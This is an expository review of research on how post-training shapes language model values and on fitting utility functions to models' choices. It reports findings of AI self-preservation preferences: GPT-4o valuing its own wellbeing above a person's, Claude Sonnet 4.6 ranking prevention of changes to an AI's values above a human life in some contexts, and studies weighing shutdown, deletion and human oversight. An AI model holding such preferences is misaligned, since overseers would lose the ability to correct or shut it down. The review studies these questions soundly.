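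To remove the confound, the researchers built a second version of the test, with newly generated queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and new sample responses that contain no refusals. Values tied to refusal in the first version still tended to move together in the second, though less strongly, so part of the change seems to concern caution in general and not only the act of refusing. The second version is an improvement, but it leaves out the queries on which cautious and permissive models differ most, so neither version is enough alone.

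Two further experiments show that the label "preferred" does not determine which way a model's values will move. Olmo became less safe after DPO on data in which people had preferred the less harmful of two responses. The researchers think this happened because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo itself would have written by that stage. When they repeated a short DPO run with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, Olmo became safer. Its values also changed more than they had in the opposite direction during the original run, which suggests that the model was easier to move in the direction it already leaned.

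### Why the two studies disagree about preference optimization

Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference optimization changes a model's values little, while the Olmo study found one of its largest shifts at that stage. Differences in the preference data probably explain part of this disagreement. In the datasets Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected responses express similar values on topics such as abortion. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues paired responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters against responses from one with 0.6 billion. The pairing was meant to improve maths and coding, but models of such different sizes may well also differ in how they handle risky requests.

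The other likely reason is that the studies count refusals differently. In the Olmo study, a model that stops refusing loses points on every value that refusals express. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, both a refusal and a balanced discussion count as neutral. If DPO taught a model to discuss the arguments about abortion instead of declining, the Olmo test could show a shift in many values while the stance test showed none. The studies also cover different topics. The stance test includes questions about climate policy and immigration, few of which request the kind of harmful help that a safety-trained model refuses.

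Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other. It would be easy to run the 550 questions on Olmo's public checkpoints. If the stances barely changed during DPO, the difference between the two results would come mostly from the tests, not the data. The results are compatible, because preference optimization can leave a model's opinions on public issues almost unchanged while making it noticeably more willing to do what users ask.

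### Reinforcement learning as the last stage

The Olmo researchers hypothesize that the model's values changed little in the final stage because of the rewards used, and that reinforcement learning with other rewards may change them more. The rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is right, which have little to do with the values in the test.

Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that went through reinforcement learning without a separate fine-tuning stage first, and the results varied widely with the training tasks. On the first benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. That rate was 10.3% after training on instruction-following tasks, 35.1% after maths and 55.7% after general tasks. So reinforcement learning can change a model's conduct a lot when earlier fine-tuning hasn't already established it.

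*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces a single trait, the tendency to give in to users, through 29 families of checkpoints. It measures how closely each checkpoint's pattern of sycophancy across questions resembles the final model's, where 1 is a perfect match. Base models had a median of 0.03. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, the resemblance reached 0.39 to 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 to 0.97 after DPO, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. But Olmo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern during reinforcement learning, and three other models acquired theirs in the last stage of training, whatever it was. The overall amount of sycophancy rose in some families and fell in others, so a study that recorded only the average would have missed most of these changes.

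Activations show a similar pattern. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved behaviour-related representations farther from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning mostly stayed in the region fine-tuning had reached. This is consistent with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning tends to stay close, in KL divergence, to the model it starts from.

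### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, set the mix of values in the training data themselves, whereas researchers in all the cases above had to estimate afterwards which values the data contained. They used survey questions from OpinionQA and compared pairs of groups divided by party, education or religion. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers differ, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each pair, they built 11 training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer, $p$, ranged from 0% to 100%.

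They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 2 7B) along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. If a trained model gives the first group's majority answer on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score is the distance by which the model overshoots the mixture it learned from:

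$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. On 100 test questions, the model gives the Democratic answer to 81, the Republican answer to 9 and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 81/90, or 0.9, and its amplification score is 0.2.

On questions that the training had covered in different wording, all five paths amplified the imbalance. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full answer probabilities. Recording only the most probable answer would produce some amplification by itself, because a model that gives one option a probability of 70% will then choose it every time. The amplification was weakest for the two paths that ended in GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. On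 questions the training had not covered, the models still shifted toward the larger group, but by less than the mixture would suggest, and the shift levelled off once that group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

Training data can pass on values even when it contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer maths problems, general-knowledge questions and puzzles about pronouns, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. This makes it less surprising that WildChat, an ordinary collection of chats with GPT-3.5, could change a model's stance on immigration so quickly.

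An agreement score compares a model only with the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans, so a score of 0.5 doesn't show how close the model is to people. A model that gives the Democratic answer to half of the questions and the Republican answer to the other half scores 0.5, though few Americans may hold that combination of views. The score is better suited to tracking a deliberate change to a model and testing whether later training can reverse it.

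### Which methods can undo an earlier preference

For this test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of party opinion, producing Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on every mixture and looked for the point at which it sided with both parties equally.

After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, all 11 copies reached a score of 0.5 when the new data contained 40% to 60% Democratic answers, regardless of their starting point. DPO preserved much more of the earlier preference. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed data with a clear majority from the other side.

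Some paths that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. If a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time, eight samples will all give that answer about 92% of the time, which leaves GRPO no differences to compare. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least effective, perhaps because DPO greatly reduces the variety of answers that GRPO needs.

Methods that compare answers may therefore have trouble reaching a stance that fine-tuning has made rare. This is a third possible explanation for the modest effect of later stages in the other studies, besides weak value gaps and rewards unrelated to values. But the experiment used multiple-choice answers and unusually one-sided data, so ordinary assistants' stances are probably easier to change than these models' were.

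A preference that later training reversed can also be easier to undo than one it reinforced. Liu and colleagues took models that had gone through two stages of training and scaled down the weight change from the second. This flipped 48% to 59% of the answers that matched the model's current preference when the second stage had reversed the first, but at most 1% when both stages had pushed the same way. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same agreement score but respond quite differently when someone partly removes their latest training.

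### The missing first measurement

The distance from the base model remains uncertain because a model's values are hardest to measure before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues do not score their three base models, which chose the first listed option on at least 94.9% of the questions. This is an extreme case of the option bias that makes base models hard to survey.

Bhatia and colleagues avoided this by letting base models write freely after the word "Response:". That works better, but if a base model's text goes off topic, it expresses no stance, and GPT-4o could classify it as neutral. The drift they measured during supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect both learning to answer questions and learning which answers to give. Learning to answer questions cannot explain all of it, because fine-tuning the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca produced different stances.

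A cleaner comparison would add a model between the base and the assistant, fine-tuned on instruction data that doesn't touch on values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) made such models as a neutral starting point for DPO. It took 50,000 examples of instruction data, used a judge model to remove any that touched on at least one of 66 values, and fine-tuned base models on 19,748 of the rest. Such a model could also show how much drift comes merely from learning to respond. However, the results on maths answers suggest that data a judge model classifies as neutral can still carry the leanings of the model that wrote it.

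Some evidence suggests that base models have value profiles worth measuring. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models choose between conflicting social roles, found that the base version of Olmo 2 favoured universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and conformity more than other models did. Supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning changed this profile drastically.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on dilemmas that set one value against another. When a prompt invited criticism of a value, GPT-4o scored the response from −2 (critical) to +2 (supportive). The average score for power was −0.67 in the base model and −1.35 in the tuned one, while the average for universalism rose from +0.15 to +0.58. On these prompts,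 tuning seems to have strengthened the base model's existing leanings. But when the prompt demanded an immediate choice in an emergency, some values shifted in opposite directions in the two models. The relative priority of universalism fell by 1.87 points in the base model and rose by 0.07 in the tuned one. The researchers treat the comparison as preliminary because it covers only one pair of models.

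## What do utility functions fitted to a model's choices reveal?

The ranking of Olmo's 265 values came from many choices between two values. Researchers fit a utility function in the same way, but from choices between outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, curing a disease or saving ten lives in Brazil. They ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and find the scores that best predict its answers. They can also estimate how much of one good the model would trade for another if they have scores for different quantities of each.

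In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method to argue that language models have coherent value systems, including some that their developers would not want. The evidence for coherence is good, and later work supports it. The evidence that these values differ from people's is much weaker, because the study compared the models with humans simulated by a language model.

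### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive $10" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They took the share of answers choosing an outcome, across both orders, as the probability that the model prefers it.

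Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders matters because models often choose by position when the two are close. GPT-4o answered "A" whether $3,000 or a car came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 preference, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted new choices considerably better.

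The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random set of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility as a fresh draw from a normal distribution each time the model considers it:

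$$U_o \sim \mathcal N(\mu_o, \sigma_o^2)$$

The model prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever the draw for $x$ is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean $\mu_x-\mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$, so

$$P(\text{model picks } x) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose $x$ has mean 1, $y$ has mean 0, and both have variance 0.5. The denominator is then 1, and the model chooses $x$ with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 0.84. If both variances were 2, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would fall to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69, even though the means are the same.

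Fitting a utility function involves finding the means and variances that best match the observed choices. These values are never unique, because adding 5 to every mean leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, as does doubling all the means and standard deviations together. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model is neutral about an outcome.

### How coherent the choices are

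Fitting software will return utilities even for random answers, so Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities mean anything, in part by using them to predict choices left out of the fit. These predictions were steadily more accurate for models with greater general ability, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU.

Another check is to count cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. No set of scores can represent a cycle. A model that decided every pair by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

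The choices also behaved like utilities in other ways. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Coherence is a fairly weak property. A model that always preferred the outcome with the longer description, or always picked the one most people would call better, would have no cycles in its preferences and would be perfectly predictable. The tests show that a list of scores summarises the model's choices well, but they don't show why it makes those choices or whether the same preferences guide anything else it does.

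### Exchange rates between lives

To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of different quantities. For $N$ units of a good $X$, such as lives in one country,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

On this curve, every tenfold increase in quantity adds the same amount of utility. They excluded goods for which the curve fitted badly.

An exchange rate is the quantity $M$ of another good $Y$ that has the same utility as $N$ units of $X$. Setting the two curves equal and solving for $M$ gives

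$$M = \exp\!\left(\frac{a_X \ln N + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

If both goods have the same slope $a$, this simplifies to $M/N = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$.

Suppose the utility of saving $N$ people is $0.5\ln N + 1.15$ in country $X$ and $0.5\ln N$ in country $Y$. Saving one life in $X$ is then worth as much as saving $e^{2.3} \approx 10$ lives in $Y$. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one life in $X$ over one life in $Y$ about 87% of the time.

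This rate depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.5, the same 87% preference would imply a rate of about 3 to 1, and with a slope of 0.25, about 100 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people will therefore seem to value people extremely unequally, even if its preference between one life and another is moderate. An exchange rate of 10 to 1 reflects both the strength of that preference and the model's sensitivity to numbers.

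By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The researchers also measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a unit from health economics that combines the length and quality of life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

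These rates come from fitted curves. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. Other ways of asking often produce different answers than forced choices do.

### What newer models show

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its exchange rates are weak evidence about current models, but the coherence has carried over to newer ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, for people of different religions and nationalities and for different animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews another follow-up, by Ren and colleagues,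 which also found that a wide range of models had reasonably coherent stated preferences.

High accuracy does not show that the newer models value countries as unequally as GPT-4o did, because a model that chose only by the number of lives saved would be just as predictable.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferences motivate the models. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two pieces of writing without being told which was which.

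Across 8,400 such pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Adding a direct appeal to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models were able to do better work. Work done for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

This is strong evidence that a model doesn't treat the outcomes it ranks highly as rewards to work for, at least in writing tasks. The ranking may still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals, and advising someone where to donate involves a choice much like the ones in the test. Most people would also want an assistant to translate equally well whoever benefits, so the null result is partly good behaviour.

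*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps the same utilities across different tasks. Mazeika and colleagues had already shown that GPT-4o's ranking barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put unrelated code before the question. Trhlik and colleagues instead embedded the choice in a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from the bare question. They used 50 outcomes and five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

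The overall order of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none otherwise.

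Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They fixed the utility of "no change" at zero and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. The figure of ten American lives for GPT-4o is a slightly different quantity, because Mazeika and colleagues compared amounts of two goods with equal utility. A ratio of utilities becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains some of the most extreme shifts. The median is less affected by this, so it seems that no single exchange rate describes any of these models.

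### Comparing two utility functions

If two models rate the same outcomes, each has a vector (a list of numbers) of utilities, and a researcher can compare the vectors. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf u, \mathbf v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's average from its entries.

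The subtraction matters because a fitted utility has no natural zero. Take the utilities $(1,0,-1)$ and $(-1,0,1)$, which rank three outcomes in opposite orders and have a cosine of −1. Adding 3 to every number gives $(4,3,2)$ and $(2,3,4)$, which describe the same preferences but have a cosine of 0.86. The cosine is meaningful here only if both vectors have an average of zero, in which case it equals the correlation.

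Even a properly computed correlation can hide the differences people care about most. In this invented example, two models agree about everything except whose life matters more:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for Alzheimer's disease | 3 | 3 |
| One life saved in country X | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| One life saved in country Y | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| A large debt | −2 | −2 |
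| Nuclear war | −3 | −3 |

The two models' utilities have a correlation of 0.993, nearly all of which comes from agreement that cures are good and wars are bad. The models can still disagree sharply about whose lives matter more. If the utility of lives rises with a slope of 0.2, the first model trades one life in X for about seven in Y, and the second trades one life in Y for about seven in X.

This happened in the results from Trhlik and colleagues. For outcomes about human life, the rank correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.42 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B. A comparison between a trained model and any reference should therefore report correlations within each kind of outcome as well as overall.

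A correlation also ignores how strong the preferences are. Two models can have a correlation of 1 even if one chooses the better outcome 60% of the time and the other does so 99% of the time.

### Why more capable models agree

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence. The cosine similarity between two models' utilities rose with their MMLU scores, and utilities varied less among models of similar ability as that ability increased. Most of the models also clustered together politically in their preferences over 150 US policy proposals.

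They hypothesize that pretraining data drives this, because developers train on overlapping collections of text. They argue by analogy with research showing that large models come to represent facts in similar ways. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) offers some support. It examined why models give such similar answers to open-ended requests, and found that fine-tuning could amplify this similarity but not introduce it. However, it studied the content of answers, not choices between outcomes.

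Shared pretraining doesn't always produce agreement, however. Part of the difference between the Llama and Gemma families over freedom and love existed before post-training, although both families learned from large amounts of web text.

Similar post-training is at least as plausible an explanation. All the models Mazeika and colleagues list are chat models, and their developers trained them toward much the same ideal of a helpful and harmless assistant. An assistant that has learned to refuse to help with violence would probably rank peace above war, however its base model ranked them.

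Developers also train models on other models' outputs, as when they fine-tune open models on WildChat or Alpaca, whose answers came from OpenAI models. Comparing base models would not fully remove this influence. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' outputs can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such outputs.

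*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) weakens the argument from convergence in factual representations to convergence in preferences. It found that models with random, untrained weights had *more* similar internal representations than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. Still, it seems unlikely that architecture alone would make two models prefer a cure to an asteroid.

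There is also a duller explanation, which is measurement noise. If two models' true utilities have a correlation $r$, noise in the fits reduces the observed correlation to about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two fits, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't noise. With a true correlation of 0.9, two small models with reliabilities of 0.5 would show 0.45, and two large ones with reliabilities of 0.95 would show 0.86. Their utilities would appear to converge even though the underlying agreement was the same. Small models are less decisive and less consistent, so this probably accounts for some of the trend. Fitting each model twice on separate sets of choices would show how much. Mazeika and colleagues found very stable utilities across sampling settings, with correlations above 0.99, but only report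 this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Nobody has separated these explanations. The most direct test would be to fit utilities to several base models of different sizes and to the assistants made from them. If larger base models already had more similar utilities, that would favour pretraining, whereas finding this pattern only in the assistants would favour post-training.

### Are these values non-human?

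Trading ten American lives for one Japanese life is a sign of non-human values only if people would choose differently, and nobody seems to have given people these same forced choices. Many people would probably not weigh all countries equally either, and might favour their own.

The study's human comparisons come from Llama 3.3 70B. To simulate politicians, the researchers told the model that it was, for example, Joe Biden, and then asked it the usual questions. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. These results are sensible, but they measure how an assistant model portrays politicians.

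Mazeika and colleagues took profiles from US census data, assigned each a party at random, and had Llama 3.1 8B simulate six citizens voting on each question. They then fine-tuned the same model to match the votes, which raised its agreement with the simulated majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that fine-tuning can move a model's utilities toward a chosen target, but they may not have moved toward those of real Americans, because models asked to imitate a population tend to exaggerate its typical views.

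One finding actually resembles people. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and found the delayed sum that each model valued equally. They compared two formulas for how the value of money falls with a delay of $n$ months:

$$D_{\text{exponential}}(n) = \delta^n \qquad\qquad D_{\text{hyperbolic}}(n) = \frac{1}{1+kn}$$

Exponential discounting takes off the same percentage every month. Hyperbolic discounting falls quickly at first and then slowly. With $k=0.1$, money a year away is worth 45% of its value now, and money five years away is worth 14%. An exponential curve that also gave 45% after one year would give only 2% after five. GPT-4o followed the hyperbolic curve closely, and larger models generally fitted it better. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so on this measure the more capable models looked more human. (The main analysis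 left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.)

The finding about self-interest is similarly ambiguous. Most people care more about their own wellbeing than about a stranger's. GPT-4o's preference has the same form, but it is worrying because it favours an AI.

A few studies have collected human judgements on related questions. *UtilityBench* (2026) had 25 people judge how bad the consequences of errors would be, and compared their judgements with those of language models on 1,500 cases. The human and model rankings had a correlation of 0.71. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), 100 Americans and a set of models completed the same 30 everyday tasks, which touched on values such as financial priorities and environmentalism. Neither study provides a human exchange rate between lives, but both show that collecting one would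 not be especially difficult.

### A choice that people also made

The best forced-choice comparison with real people is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Human raters chose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written which, and could also say they had no preference.

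| Items | GPT-4 text chosen by models | GPT-4 text chosen by people | GPT-3.5 text chosen by models | GPT-3.5 text chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Comparing the models' choices with the human column is much more informative than looking at the models' choices alone. People also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, so part of the models' preference for them may reflect better writing. For products, most people preferred the human-written advert, while the models strongly preferred the AI-written one. For films described by GPT-3.5, there was no difference.

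The human sample was small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The 53-point gap on products is too large for a few unusual raters to explain entirely, but the smaller gaps on papers and films could easily change with a larger sample.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favours its own writing. After accounting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. So models from different developers mostly share a taste for AI-written text. This is another case where models converge, but here people differ.

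The reanalysis also casts some doubt on treating "always A" as indifference. In the typical set of choices Żatuchin examined, position decided about 40% of the pairs. Leaving those pairs out changed the measured preference by about 15 points on average and by as much as 42. A model can have a real preference and still choose by position much of the time. Averaging over both orders then makes the preference look weaker than it is.

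### Can a base model have a utility function?

Mazeika and colleagues' published list of models includes no base models, and nobody else seems to have fitted utilities of this kind to one. The calculation would be easy because it requires only the probabilities of "A" and "B" after each prompt, but it is unclear whether a base model's probabilities reflect preferences.

A base model may not treat the prompt as a question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the base version of Ministral 3 3B continuing an instruction as text, while the instruction-tuned version responds to it. When base models answer with a letter, they often give the same one every time, so averaging over both orders of the options gives all the outcomes the same utility. Equal utilities may mean that a chat model is indifferent, but a base model more likely never compared the outcomes.

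A more basic difficulty is that a base model imitates many speakers, and a group can have incoherent preferences even if each speaker's are coherent. Suppose the text after the prompt is equally likely to come from three people. One prefers $x$ to $y$ to $z$, another prefers $y$ to $z$ to $x$, and the last prefers $z$ to $x$ to $y$. A model that imitated them perfectly would choose $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each two-thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, which is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. A utility function could therefore fit a base model poorly even if the model had learned human preferences, and a better fit after post-training might only mean that the model now answers as a single character.

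The size of the fitted utilities would also be hard to compare. If a base model chose $x$ over $y$ 60% of the time and its trained version did so 99% of the time, the gap between the mean utilities of $x$ and $y$ would grow from 0.25 to 2.33, assuming the two variances sum to 1. Both models prefer $x$, and some of that ninefold growth might only reflect tuned models' trouble with spreading their answers across the options, which *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found in three model families.

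Sentence completion suits a base model better than a forced choice. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models openings such as "We are" and examined the completions. Nearly all the base models and some of the instruction-tuned ones wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about other groups, as people tend to. A researcher could write similar openings in which a character has to choose between two outcomes, much like the coin-toss test on Claude's base model, and fit utilities to the completions. Those utilities would describe the characters the model writes on average, so they would depend on the openings.

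Ratings are another option. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, about 500 people per task rated short scenarios on matters such as the US labour market, and the researchers gave the same scenarios to five base models and six instruction-tuned ones. The base models gave less reliable answers, but the study compares people, base models and instruction-tuned models on the same questions, which no study of fitted utilities has yet done.

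## How much of a measured preference comes from the way of asking?

Surveys, forced choices and scored free-text questions are all instruments, meaning ways of asking for a preference or scoring it. If another reasonable instrument would have put the same two models twice as far apart, the measured distance depends partly on the instrument. The order of the answer options can change a survey result, but switching to a different kind of question seems to matter much more, at least for preferences about a model's own treatment. Several groups have asked about similar things in that area in different ways and reached different conclusions.

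### Points against pain, points against shutdown

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine models play a text game. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many as possible. In one version, choosing 3 also brings momentary pain. In another, choosing 2 brings pleasure. The researchers described the intensity either with a number up to 10 or with one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure, and ran each version 50 times.

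They were looking for a switch point, the intensity at which a model stops taking the points. If $x$ is the intensity, they fit the curve

$$P(\text{model picks } 3) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x)}}$$

and the switch point is where this equals one half, at $x = -b_0/b_1$. With $b_0 = 6$ and $b_1 = -1.5$, for example, a model would take the points 95% of the time at intensity 2, half the time at 4 and 5% of the time at 6.

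Four of the nine models made a clear switch in at least one of the four combinations of feeling and scale, but only Cohere's Command R+ did so in all four. GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain when the scale used numbers, but made no clear switch when it used words. Some answers on the verbal scale were strange. For example, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the points when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models misread some phrases. They do not compare the two scales numerically because they have different numbers of steps.

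Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with six things that could happen to an AI: shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight and, as a reward, free time. Testing these six outcomes on eight models gave 48 combinations. Only five (10.4%) met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off.

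This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that capable models have coherent preferences, because the two groups define "coherent" differently. For Mazeika and colleagues, choices are coherent if a single list of scores can predict them. Mikaelson and colleagues require a model to give up points as the threat grows, without going back and forth. Claude Opus 4.1 never changed its choice as the level of shutdown rose, which counts as no trade-off, although a model that cared more about points than about shutdown would do the same. GPT-4o's choices swung from one extreme to the other as the level of deletion rose, but this counted only as a weak trade-off because the change was uneven. The 10.4% figure is therefore partly a result of strict rules.

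Trhlik and colleagues' result falls in between, since the writing task around a forced choice shifted exchange rates but not the broad order of outcomes. In a second experiment, they had models compare 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and "more democratic". For Llama 3.3 70B, switching between writing tasks changed the choices significantly in 37% of the comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce. The bare question was not a neutral baseline either, since all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher there than they did on average across the tasks.

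These studies used different outcomes, models and instruments, so nobody can tell from them alone which difference caused the disagreement.

### The same outcomes through five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concern a model's own situation, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and memory between conversations. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, faced every outcome through five instruments:

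- a forced choice between two outcomes, in Mazeika and colleagues' wording
- the points game with a numeric scale, in Mikaelson and colleagues' wording
- the points game with a verbal scale, adapted from Keeling and colleagues
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose

Running everything five times produced 11,400 scored elicitations. The instruments use different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common average and spread. This removes any overall difference between models and leaves each model's profile, meaning which outcomes it accepts more readily than others.

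### Splitting the variation by source

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. It treats each measurement as one draw from all the measurements a researcher could reasonably have made, and estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from each source. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that reliability is always relative to a chosen range of conditions, so a thermometer that is reliable across days may not be reliable across rooms.

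The two most important sources of variation here are the model and the combination of model and instrument. Suppose that forced choices show a much stronger preference against shutdown in model A than in model B. If the points game shows the same gap, the difference comes from the models. If it shows the opposite gap, the difference comes from the combination of model and instrument, and neither result describes the models alone. The table breaks down the variation by source.

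| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Order of outcomes common to all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Changes in that order with the instrument, the same for all models | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold across instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the instrument | 18.6% |
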